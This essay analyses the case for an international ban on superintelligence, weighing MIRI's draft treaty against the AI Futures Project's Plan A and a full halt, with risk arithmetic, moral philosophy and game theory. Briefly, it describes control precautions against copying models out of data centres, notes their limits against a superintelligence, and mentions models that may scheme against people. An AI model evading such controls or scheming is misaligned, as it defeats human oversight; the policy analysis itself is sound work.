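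A critic can apply this argument to the ban itself. In the earlier example where the hazard doubled every five years, somebody who thought superintelligence 90% likely to end in disaster would put the risk over 20 years at 38%, even with a ban in force. If a 10% chance is unacceptable in all circumstances, so is that ban. Scher and colleagues can avoid this conclusion only if "unacceptable" means unacceptable when a safer course is available. That is the natural reading, because people ordinarily think about danger this way. A patient, for example, may accept a 10% risk of dying in an operation when the disease is likely to be fatal. But on that reading the case for a ban depends on comparing it with the alternatives.

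So they do concede that probability matters to the decision to have a ban. They write that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and they would presumably drop this one if they thought the chance of extinction was one in a trillion. But the ban itself does not have to mention probability, because a rule does not have to include the reasons for adopting it. For example, a town council might set a speed limit of 30 km/h outside a school after studying how often children die at different speeds. A driver who passes at 50 still breaks the law if the street is empty, and cannot ask the court to work out how dangerous the drive was.

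Scher and colleagues cite a closer precedent, the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. They think that numerical caps of this kind prevent disputes over vaguer language. To enforce the 1974 cap, officials had to estimate the size of an explosion, but they did not have to decide whether the test made war more likely.

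The distinction determines who judges the danger, and when. Under a licensing system, developers and regulators argue over each project, and the developer usually knows the most about it and has the most to gain from approval. Under a ban, negotiators can make one judgement in advance that covers every project. The rule still depends on a probability, just as the council's speed limit depends on how many accidents it will tolerate for the sake of faster traffic. But the fourth premise is weaker than it looked, because regulators who license projects have to keep judging the danger, and the ban's inspectors mostly do not.

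### Why absolute prohibitions have trouble with risk

Philosophers have argued for decades about a more general form of the problem. Some moral theories hold that certain acts are always wrong, whatever good they would do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that it is always wrong to punish somebody known to be innocent. Such theories need a way to treat acts that only might be of the forbidden kind.

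In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine two skiers heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots the skier first. Suppose the marksman ought to shoot a skier who means to kill, but must never shoot one who is innocent. The marksman does not know what either skier intends.

If any chance that the target is innocent rules out the shot, the marksman can never fire, and by the same standard a court could never convict anyone. If only certain innocence rules it out, the prohibition almost never applies. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence would forbid most computing if it covered everything with any chance of leading to a catastrophe, and would forbid nothing if it covered only projects certain to cause one.

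The remaining option is a cut-off, such as forbidding any shot with more than a 5% chance of hitting an innocent person. Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The marksman may then shoot either one alone. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96^2, or about 7.8%, so the marksman is forbidden to shoot both.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why this is odd. Some acts are fine separately but terrible together. For example, cutting either the red or the blue wire might make a bomb safe, while cutting both would set it off. In that case, each cut changes what the other does. The two shots do not affect each other, so if each is right whether or not the marksman fires the other, firing both should be right too.

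One might apply the cut-off to the whole series of acts. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.005%, a thousandth of the 5% cut-off. After a million convictions close to that limit, they would have punished about 50 innocent people, so the cut-off would forbid the entire justice system. If each juror counted only their own past verdicts, one who had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in the next trial, where a new juror would need 95%. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes such a person as having used up a lifetime's "moral risk budget", and thinks it implausible that morality works like this. Tarsney also shows that a thousand independent acts, each with a 1% chance of killing an innocent person, together have a 99.996% chance of killing at least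 one.

#### Two replies, and how they fare with extinction

In *Moral Absolutism Defended*, Hawley (2008) proposes deciding in two steps. The agent first rules out every option, including every combination of acts, that is too likely to break the prohibition. The agent then picks the best remaining option, perhaps by maximising expected benefit. The marksman would rule out shooting both skiers, then shoot one.

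Hawley's method gives no answer when it excludes every option. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) gives the example of a doctor with 30 patients, each of whom has a 90% chance of being cured by drug A and a 10% chance of being harmed by it. For drug B the chances are reversed. One absolute rule forbids any plan that is more than 95% likely to harm somebody, and another forbids giving a patient the more dangerous drug. If everyone gets drug A, the chance that somebody is harmed is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, so the first rule excludes that plan. The second rule excludes every other plan. No plan is left, even though drug A is plainly the best choice for each patient. Leaders who strongly suspect a covert project could be in the same position if keeping the ban and ending it both carry more risk than the cut-off allows.

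Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, base the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 4% chance of being shot while innocent, but nobody faces the combined 7.8% chance. If 4% is low enough for each skier, the marksman may shoot both.

Huemer objects that this reply allows some terrible acts. Suppose the cut-off is 10% and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by firing a nuclear missile at a city chosen at random from ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The reply would forbid the shot but allow the missile, because no individual in the ten cities faces more than a 10% chance of death.

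The reply faces a more direct difficulty with superintelligence because, as Huemer and Lee-Stronach both point out, it stops working when several risks fall on the same person. Huemer thinks such cases are comparatively rare, but every risk of extinction falls on everyone. If 100 companies each ran an independent 1% risk of killing everyone, every person alive would face a 63% chance of death and could object to that. (If the risks all depended on the same unsolved technical problem, the projects would tend to succeed or fail together, and the total could be much closer to 1%.) An ethic of individual rights therefore supports a limit on the total risk rather than a separate allowance for each developer.

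A moral case for the ban has to be about imposing risk. A prohibition on intentional killing alone would not apply to the developers of a superintelligence, because they would not intend to kill anyone.

#### Two ways out

Suppose a theory forbids certain acts whatever the alternatives are, including some that are merely risky, and always gives a verdict. Lee-Stronach proves that such a theory will sometimes forbid an option that is at least as good as every other in all circumstances and better in some. For example, a doctor who may never use a certain dangerous drug must withhold it even when it might work and the only other treatment is sure to be fatal. The solution is to let the prohibition depend on the alternatives, and Lee-Stronach thinks that most supposedly absolutist theories already do.

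A rule never to build superintelligence, whatever the alternative, would fail if a more dangerous superintelligence were otherwise certain to arrive. An advocate of a ban could avoid this problem by ruling out superintelligence only while a safer course is open, but somebody would then have to decide which course is safer.

Huemer proposes giving up absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with some large but finite weight *W*, a violation with probability *p* counts with weight *p* × *W*. This requires no cut-off, and combining acts causes no paradox. Advocates of a ban can easily accept this, since extinction is so bad that even a small probability of it outweighs very large benefits, which is roughly how Scher and colleagues argue. But they would also have to accept that some probability of extinction is low enough to justify building superintelligence.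 If extinction were a million times worse than going without the benefits, that probability would be one in a million.

An arbitrary threshold is easier to defend in a law than in a moral principle. Tarsney asks why an act should be entirely innocent at a 27% chance of wrongdoing and forbidden at 28%, and defenders of a moral theory with such a threshold owe some answer. Legislators can reply that they had to draw the line somewhere. They can think a treaty should set a numerical limit without believing that a training run of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP is morally different from one of 0.99 × 10^24.

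### Does a ban promise an outcome?

Advocates could answer the original objection by saying that a ban is a rule about conduct. A country that outlaws murder knows that some murders will still happen, but it has not judged any number of them acceptable. In the same way, governments that ban superintelligence have not accepted the risk that somebody cheats, and whoever cheats is to blame for that risk.

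A ban that leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe through cheating does not permit anyone to run a 2% risk. But a government that outlaws murder also decides how many police officers to pay for, and a critic can say that this decision shows how much crime it will tolerate. Similarly, if governments could have paid for stricter verification and chose not to, a critic can still argue that the ban implies a tolerance for risk.

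The reply also fits the MIRI draft awkwardly, because the draft's ban is meant to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere, and it is hard to defend such a rule without asking how likely it is to succeed. Scher and colleagues compare their first article with an existing protocol against lasers designed to blind people. That protocol forbids states to use or transfer the weapons, but it is not meant to prevent every test or accidental creation of one. Scher and colleagues want a stronger rule because a single superintelligence, built by anyone, could be fatal. Each party would also have to prevent development on its own territory and help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere.

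Finally, the reply does not apply to much of the remaining risk, because that part involves no cheating. If somebody stumbled on a dangerous method in a training run below 10^22 FLOP, the run would have needed no approval, because the negotiators chose to leave runs of that size alone.

### Do developers get a risk budget?

A second reply is that a risk threshold lets developers use their own estimates to justify going ahead. If a regulator licenses any project with less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company that estimates its risk at 0.8% may proceed. If ten companies each have a 0.8% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.992^10, or 7.7%. A company that estimates its risk at 1.2% also has an incentive to find a more optimistic method. Under a ban, no company may proceed, whatever its estimate.

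This seems to be the best answer to the fourth premise. A licensing regulator could set one limit on risk for the whole world and divide it among applicants, but it would still let each company impose some risk on everyone for its own profit, which a ban does not do.

Society still has something like a risk budget, because the draft does not limit the number of training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a one-in-100-million chance of leading to a catastrophe and that developers complete 100,000 a year. The risk is then 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 20 years. This probably overstates the danger, because small runs are either harmless in general or become dangerous together when methods improve. In that second case, the draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless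 the Executive Council approves it for longer.

This reply refutes the claim that a ban is equivalent to licensing, but not the claim that the ban's designers have chosen some total level of risk, even if they did so without calculating it.

### Do officials only have to count?

The remaining reply is that under a ban, officials would count chips and operations, and nobody would have to estimate whether a superintelligence was safe, which is the judgement officials are least able to make. This is true of much of the MIRI draft, but not all of it.

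| What officials decide | Test in the draft |
|---|---|
| Whether a training run is too large | Number of operations |
| Whether a cluster needs monitoring | Processing power and memory |
| Whether a monitored run may use a given method | Whether the method is on the approved list |
| Whether to pause a monitored run | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviour |
| Whether to allow an exception, even above the ceiling | Whether the head of the technical body considers the activity safe |
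| Whether a party may buy machines for making AI chips | The risk that it will divert them or leave the agreement |

The first three tests support the reply. The last three require judgements of danger, and the power to grant exceptions is a small licensing system inside the ban. A company with a large medical model could ask to exceed 10^24 FLOP by arguing that its project was safe, which is the argument a categorical prohibition is supposed to exclude. Negotiators could remove the exceptions and accept the loss of some useful models, but companies would then probably dispute the ban's scope instead, as they did with the Delaney Clause.

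Even numerical limits depend on a judgement of how dangerous a given amount of computation is, and that judgement has to change as methods improve. That is still much easier to judge than whether a superintelligence would be safe. Researchers have trained many models with around 10^22 FLOP and can study how they behave, and officials who set the limit too low can raise it later. Nobody can study a superintelligence before it exists, and a mistaken approval might be impossible to reverse. Officials would therefore still have to estimate risk, but mostly for systems they can examine.

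## Why do advocates prefer a ban that leaves some risk?

Campaigners for a ban rarely promise complete safety. PauseAI, which campaigns for a treaty to pause advanced general-purpose AI, calls the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. The case for a ban therefore depends largely on how it compares with the alternative.

### A ban or a continued race

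No government can eliminate AI risk, so advocates compare the risk under a ban with the risk of continued development. If companies keep trying to build superintelligence, the chance that one succeeds within 20 years may be close to 100%. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, continued development carries a risk of about 20%. In the earlier 20-year examples, a ban cut this to about 2% when the yearly hazard stayed constant and to 8% when the hazard doubled every five years, so even a ban that fails quite often could remove more than half of the risk.

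A critic can reply that being better than an unrestrained race is too low a standard for a ban. Governments could also slow AI down without stopping it, as the AI Futures Project recommends in Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. If they are right, advocates have to show that a ban is better than a supervised slowdown, which is much harder.

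The comparison also depends on how likely governments are to adopt each plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes the political transformation it needs. The same objection applies to the MIRI draft. MIRI asks whether verification would work if governments were frightened enough to accept it, and admits that today they are not.

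Campaigners have to consider how likely a plan is to be adopted as well as how safe it is, because a slightly less safe plan with a much better chance of adoption could save more lives. A government that has already decided to act doesn't face this tradeoff and can choose the safer plan. PauseAI argues that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies. That is a sensible reason to campaign for a pause, but it does not show that a pause is the safest policy.

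### What extra years would buy

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says that a plan in which American companies race ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. A ban that collapsed after three years would have given 18 times as long. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares hope for much more time. They point out that the world has avoided a large-scale nuclear war for eighty years, and think that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough".

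Suppose that a superintelligence built today would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by a twentieth of its current value. If a ban lasts ten years and then collapses, the chance has fallen to

0.5 × 0.95^10 ≈ 30%.

The failed ban would also have given everyone ten years of life that a catastrophe might otherwise have taken. It would have raised the eventual danger only if the restarted race was at least 1.67 times as dangerous as it would have been after ten years of undisturbed research. But if research under a ban lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1% of its value each year, the chance falls only to 45% after ten years, and a restarted race that was 11% more dangerous would cancel the gain.

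A ban could slow alignment research. An older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that the field made little progress before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly worked on theory. It also argues that almost any advance in alignment makes AI more capable, so a ban on capability advances would hold back alignment too. That history is less discouraging now than when the essay appeared, because the MIRI draft would let researchers keep studying today's models, which are far more capable than anything available before 2020. It is uncertain whether lessons from these models would carry over to a superintelligence.

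In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, an advocate of Plan A argued that alignment research needs more than time, and that researchers could also use smarter AI assistants, more computing power for experiments, and more money and talent. A defender of the draft replied that a team that needed a large experiment could ask the international body for computing power, and independent researchers could check that the team really needed it. That would help with a few well-defined experiments, but it would not provide millions of AI researchers.

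Some supporters of a long halt would use the time to raise human intelligence through genetic engineering, so that smarter people could work on alignment. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, an author replied that making the whole population much smarter would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved very quickly. The author also doubted that smarter people would be more cautious, since many very intelligent people already work at the companies racing to build superintelligence.

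A ban would also delay benefits, such as the cancer cures that Astral Codex Ten imagines arriving by 2035 under Plan A.

### Would frightened governments cheat?

MIRI expects leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone to go to extreme lengths to prevent it. If the existing checks left them in doubt, they would spend billions on better ones and then insist on more intrusive ones. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint", because other states might attack the AI infrastructure of a state that couldn't prove its compliance. Leaders who doubted the danger would still have to consider how the others might react. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that few of them would want to test a coalition such as the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom if all six believed their survival was at stake.

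The usual reply is that each side would still gain by secretly exceeding any limit they had agreed on. A small model shows how far this is true. Suppose two states each choose a level of AI, *x*. Each unit of AI gives its owner a benefit *a* and an advantage *g* that comes at the rival's expense. Each state's AI also endangers both states, and the harm to each is *c* × *x*² ÷ 2.

- The two states together do best if each chooses *x* = *a* ÷ 2*c*, because their advantages over each other cancel out and both bear the danger.
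- A state that considers only itself does best at *x* = (*a* + *g*) ÷ *c*, which is always higher.
- By moving from the agreed level to the selfish one, a state gains (*a*/2 + *g*)² ÷ 2*c*.

A more frightened government has a larger *c*. If *a* and *g* are both 1 and *c* rises from 1 to 10, the agreed level falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the selfish level from 2 to 0.2. The selfish level is still four times the agreed level, so fear alone doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. But the gain from cheating falls from 1.125 to about 0.11. A 20% chance of a penalty worth 2, which is an expected penalty of 0.4, would therefore be more than enough to deter cheating when *c* is 10, but too small when *c* is 1.

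This supports MIRI's view that fear would make deterrence easier, provided that both governments are afraid. If one of them thinks the danger is exaggerated, it gains more from cheating, and its rival may not know. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without confirmation that Beijing was complying, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. One participant in the Plan A discussion thought countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain from cheating, which is probably true but is a reason to trust their honour rather than their fear.

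A country's interests may also differ from those of its leaders. One reader of Plan A objected that the deal could make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer while reducing the power of the officials who would have to sign it. The reply was that those officials are losing the race and could lose their power or their lives if America won. By that reasoning, they would want a deal but might abandon it if China took the lead.

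Even a government that wanted to comply might not control its own companies well. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of a treaty plan from ControlAI, describes Chinese technology enforcement as "selective and uneven", because regulators act in campaigns when the state or party tells them to. The paper says this is not necessarily fatal, since China's civil nuclear industry has a better record and international inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies.

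ControlAI would address the problem of trust by making the obligations conditional. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour propose international agreements whose provisions take effect only after enough countries have joined. Members would then monitor one another, and violators would face export controls, sanctions and trade embargoes. States could also claim a right of self-defence against a country that pursued superintelligence.

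Leahy and Alfour think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system would threaten its own government. They do not want the United States to be the only country that stops building data centres, because data centres and existing AI also have great military and economic value. This distinction fits the model above, since a frightened government may have little interest in building a superintelligence but will still be tempted to keep some of the chips and methods that bring it closer to one.

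### Tightening the ban and dismantling the chip industry

If some violations get past a ban, its members can change the rules. The most drastic suggestion is to dismantle the chip supply chain, an option that Scher and colleagues considered and decided against. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment needed to build those machines. Governments would also disperse the engineering teams so that their shared knowledge was lost. The participant estimated that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier AI again would take 10–20 years, even in a full-speed race. The parties could use that time to negotiate another agreement.

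China's experience offers some support for a delay of roughly ten years. Another participant cited a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine in 2025. The machine had not yet made any working chips, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028. The participant estimated that China started in about 2019, so meeting that target would take it nine years. Rebuilding might go faster if the designs survived and the engineers came back, and if there were no export controls like those China had to work around. It could also go slower, because China could still buy many parts from foreign suppliers, which might no longer exist when rebuilding began.

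A milder version would stop production of advanced lithography machines, retire the existing ones over several years and buy back AI chips. Its proposer expected this to return new computer hardware to roughly its 2005 level, but thought it would be much harder to pass than a ban on AI training alone because it would affect every kind of computer.

The participants disagreed about the financial cost of full dismantling. Its proposer thought the cost might be no more than twice that of Plan A, because Plan A would also disappoint investors who expected rapid growth. Another participant replied that delaying enormous growth for a century should cost much more than twice as much as delaying it for ten years. The proposer accepted this but still expected the initial stock market crash under Plan A to be 30–50% as large as the crash under dismantling. If so, Plan A's political advantage is smaller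 than it first appears, because governments would face an angry industry either way.

Members may also want to tighten a ban when they are least able to agree on it. If a leak showed that one of them had cheated, the others might prefer to resume their own projects. Dismantling the industry would also do little to stop a stolen algorithm from running on a few hidden chips. The promise that governments can tighten the ban later is most convincing for gradual problems, such as a limit that has become too high, but tightening could come too late to stop a covert project that is already close to success.

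### Plan A, Plan S and the MIRI ban

The AI Futures Project regards Plan S, the full halt, as a serious option, and one author said it might even be better than Plan A. Its preferred version of Plan S would stop AI progress for at least three to five years and then resume it more slowly than Plan A would.

| | MIRI ban | Plan A | Plan S, version its authors like best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger general AI | Prohibited until safety conditions are met | Allowed in steps under joint supervision | Halted for at least three to five years, then allowed slowly |
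| Superintelligence | Potentially after decades | About ten years after the deal begins, if alignment is solved | Later than under Plan A |
| Main safeguard against a covert project | Find it and stop it | Find it, and stay ahead of it | Find it and stop it during the halt |

The last row contains one of the best arguments for Plan A. One reader inferred from the scenario that a Chinese covert project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. Under Plan A, declared systems would match those experts by about 2035, so the covert project would be about eight years behind. China's government could gain little from secret AI weaker than the AI everyone else was using legally. The declared systems could also help strengthen other countries' defences and improve the search for cheats.

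If everyone else stops, the same project leads as soon as it makes any progress, so a ban depends much more heavily on detection.

Supporters of the longer halt reply that a secret AI would struggle to take over a world with few advanced chips and robots, and that China and the United States would be too afraid to try. They also have several objections to letting declared AI improve.

Plan A depends on keeping powerful AI under control before anyone can be sure of its aims. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards would search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. These precautions are meant for systems about as able as the best humans, and would not work on a superintelligence. A critic doubted that dozens of companies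 would apply them properly every time for years. One of Plan A's authors conceded that somebody is more likely to misjudge the danger and move too fast under Plan A than under Plan S.

The critics also think Plan S has a simpler rule, which one of them summarised as not training new AI until there is a very strong consensus in favour. Plan A needs regulators to keep making fine judgements about which developments are safe. In one participant's invented example of the problem, an Indian company releases a model trained with a new dataset, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the model is smarter than its test scores suggest, but the American regulator has only 200 staff, some of whom are busy with environmental complaints about an offshore computing cluster. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method.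 A month later, researchers find signs that the method may make models more inclined to scheme against people, but the president is occupied with a war and a conference.

The story's author doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half, and thought governments could more reliably control physical objects such as chips and factories. This is a strong objection to Plan A. It also applies to the research restrictions in the MIRI draft, although a prohibition on large training runs would leave officials fewer borderline cases to judge.

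The authors prefer Plan A mainly because either deal may fail early. One of them estimated a roughly 35–40% chance that a deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within five years, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If a deal failed after three years, Plan A would already have used improved AI for a great deal of alignment research, while Plan S would mainly have gained time. The same author guessed that Plan S was also more likely to fail, because better AI could help stabilise a deal. In another discussion, an advocate of Plan A reported that agreements to halt AI had often broken down in wargames, though the players may have been less frightened than the leaders who would sign such a treaty.

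But the chips built up under Plan A could make the race after a collapse much faster. Forethought adds that Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and learn the best American algorithms. China would then be much more likely to win that race, perhaps leaving a single dictator in charge of the world. Davidson still thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. A ban that froze both chips and research would leave the two countries closer to where they started.

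Plan S would lose this advantage if the chip industry kept growing. One participant noticed that the scenario's description of Plan S might allow this, and warned that decades of better and cheaper chips could make the halt do more harm than good. The participant recommended cutting the number of chips and factories and banning research into more efficient chips. Another participant suggested a compromise: governments would restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. The participant thought this could often delay superintelligence by 15–30 years.

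The choice between Plan A and a longer halt depends heavily on whether AI at the level of top experts would be both controllable and useful for alignment. If so, a few years of its work could be worth decades of human research. One critic expected that the tasks AI does well would not be the ones holding alignment research back. If the critic is right, Plan A adds danger for little benefit, and a longer halt is better as long as governments can make it last.

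### Leaving the work to the least careful

A ban might also make any superintelligence that was still built more dangerous, because cautious developers would obey the ban and the builder would probably be somebody willing to break the law or ignore other countries' threats. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* accepts that if one country paused alone, the first AI with general human-level abilities might come from "a non-cooperative actor", and that this would probably be a bad outcome. It proposes an international treaty with sanctions and possibly military enforcement. Strong enforcement would reduce the number of projects outside the ban, but it probably wouldn't make the remaining ones more careful.

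Suppose that without a ban a careful developer is certain to build superintelligence first, with a risk *D*_careful of catastrophe. With a ban, there is a chance *B* that an outlaw builds it, with a risk *D*_outlaw. The ban raises the total risk if

*B* > *D*_careful ÷ *D*_outlaw.

If the careful developer's risk is 10% and the outlaw's is 50%, the ban raises the overall risk when the outlaw's chance of success exceeds 20%. In the earlier 20-year example with a constant hazard, that chance was about 10%, so the ban would lower the risk from 10% to 5%. In the example where the hazard doubled every five years, the chance was 42%, so the ban would raise the risk from 10% to 21%.

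The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks that careful developers would probably fail too. If superintelligence would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe when built by careful developers and a 95% chance when built by an outlaw, a ban increases the risk only if the outlaw has more than an 84% chance of building it. This explains much of the disagreement between advocates and critics. Most advocates think that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so they see little added risk in excluding the careful developers.

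Leahy and Alfour also deny that today's leading companies are careful. They accuse the companies of publishing key techniques and neglecting security, and note that unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release because of its hacking abilities. If these companies are reckless, *D*_careful is much closer to *D*_outlaw, and the case for the ban is stronger.

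One critic in the Plan A discussion, who thought Anthropic had been unusually responsible, worried more about what happens after a ban. The critic argued that governments can watch two leading laboratories fairly easily, but after a long pause any of thousands of companies with large data centres might be able to build something dangerous. Researchers would also keep working in private and publish everything once the pause ended, causing a surge of progress. The critic thought a permanent pause would be good if it held, but a pause that broke down early would leave the world worse off. PauseAI likewise warns that a pause can backfire if governments implement it badly.

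### Losing sight of what is possible

While companies compete in public, their newest models show roughly what a given amount of computing power can achieve. A ban would remove much of that evidence. After ten years, inspectors might find signs that 50,000 chips were missing and not know whether those were enough to build a superintelligence. The critic who worried about a surge also thought that safety researchers solve problems more easily once they can see them, and that a pause would leave researchers guessing what the next generation of AI could do.

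MIRI discusses a possible remedy without endorsing it. The international authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they expected a covert project to have, and see how far it got. The author sometimes thinks this resembles the test attacks that companies commission on their own computer systems, and at other times thinks the authorities would be chasing "a ghost off of a cliff". The author argues that if the authorities could oversee such work safely, there would be little need for a ban, because governments could let companies continue under strict international safety rules. The author thinks that approach would still carry an unacceptable risk of losing control. But having no idea how far a covert project could get also sounds bad to the author, especially as the uncertainty grows over decades, so the author leaves the question to negotiators.

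Choosing the size of the project would be difficult because MIRI's guess at the number of hidden chips covers a fifty-fold range. A project at the low end could fail and give false reassurance, since a real cheat might have more chips or better ideas. A project at the high end would have about as much computing power as the covert project in the AI Futures scenario. If it succeeded, the authorities would have created what the ban was meant to prevent, or at least a method somebody could steal.

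Tracking how much it costs to reproduce the abilities of older models would be safer. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 once cost around $43,000 and now costs about $73. Inspectors could repeat such measurements every year with models too weak to be dangerous. They would see how quickly known methods were getting cheaper, but they would miss a secret discovery or a method that helps only at large scale.
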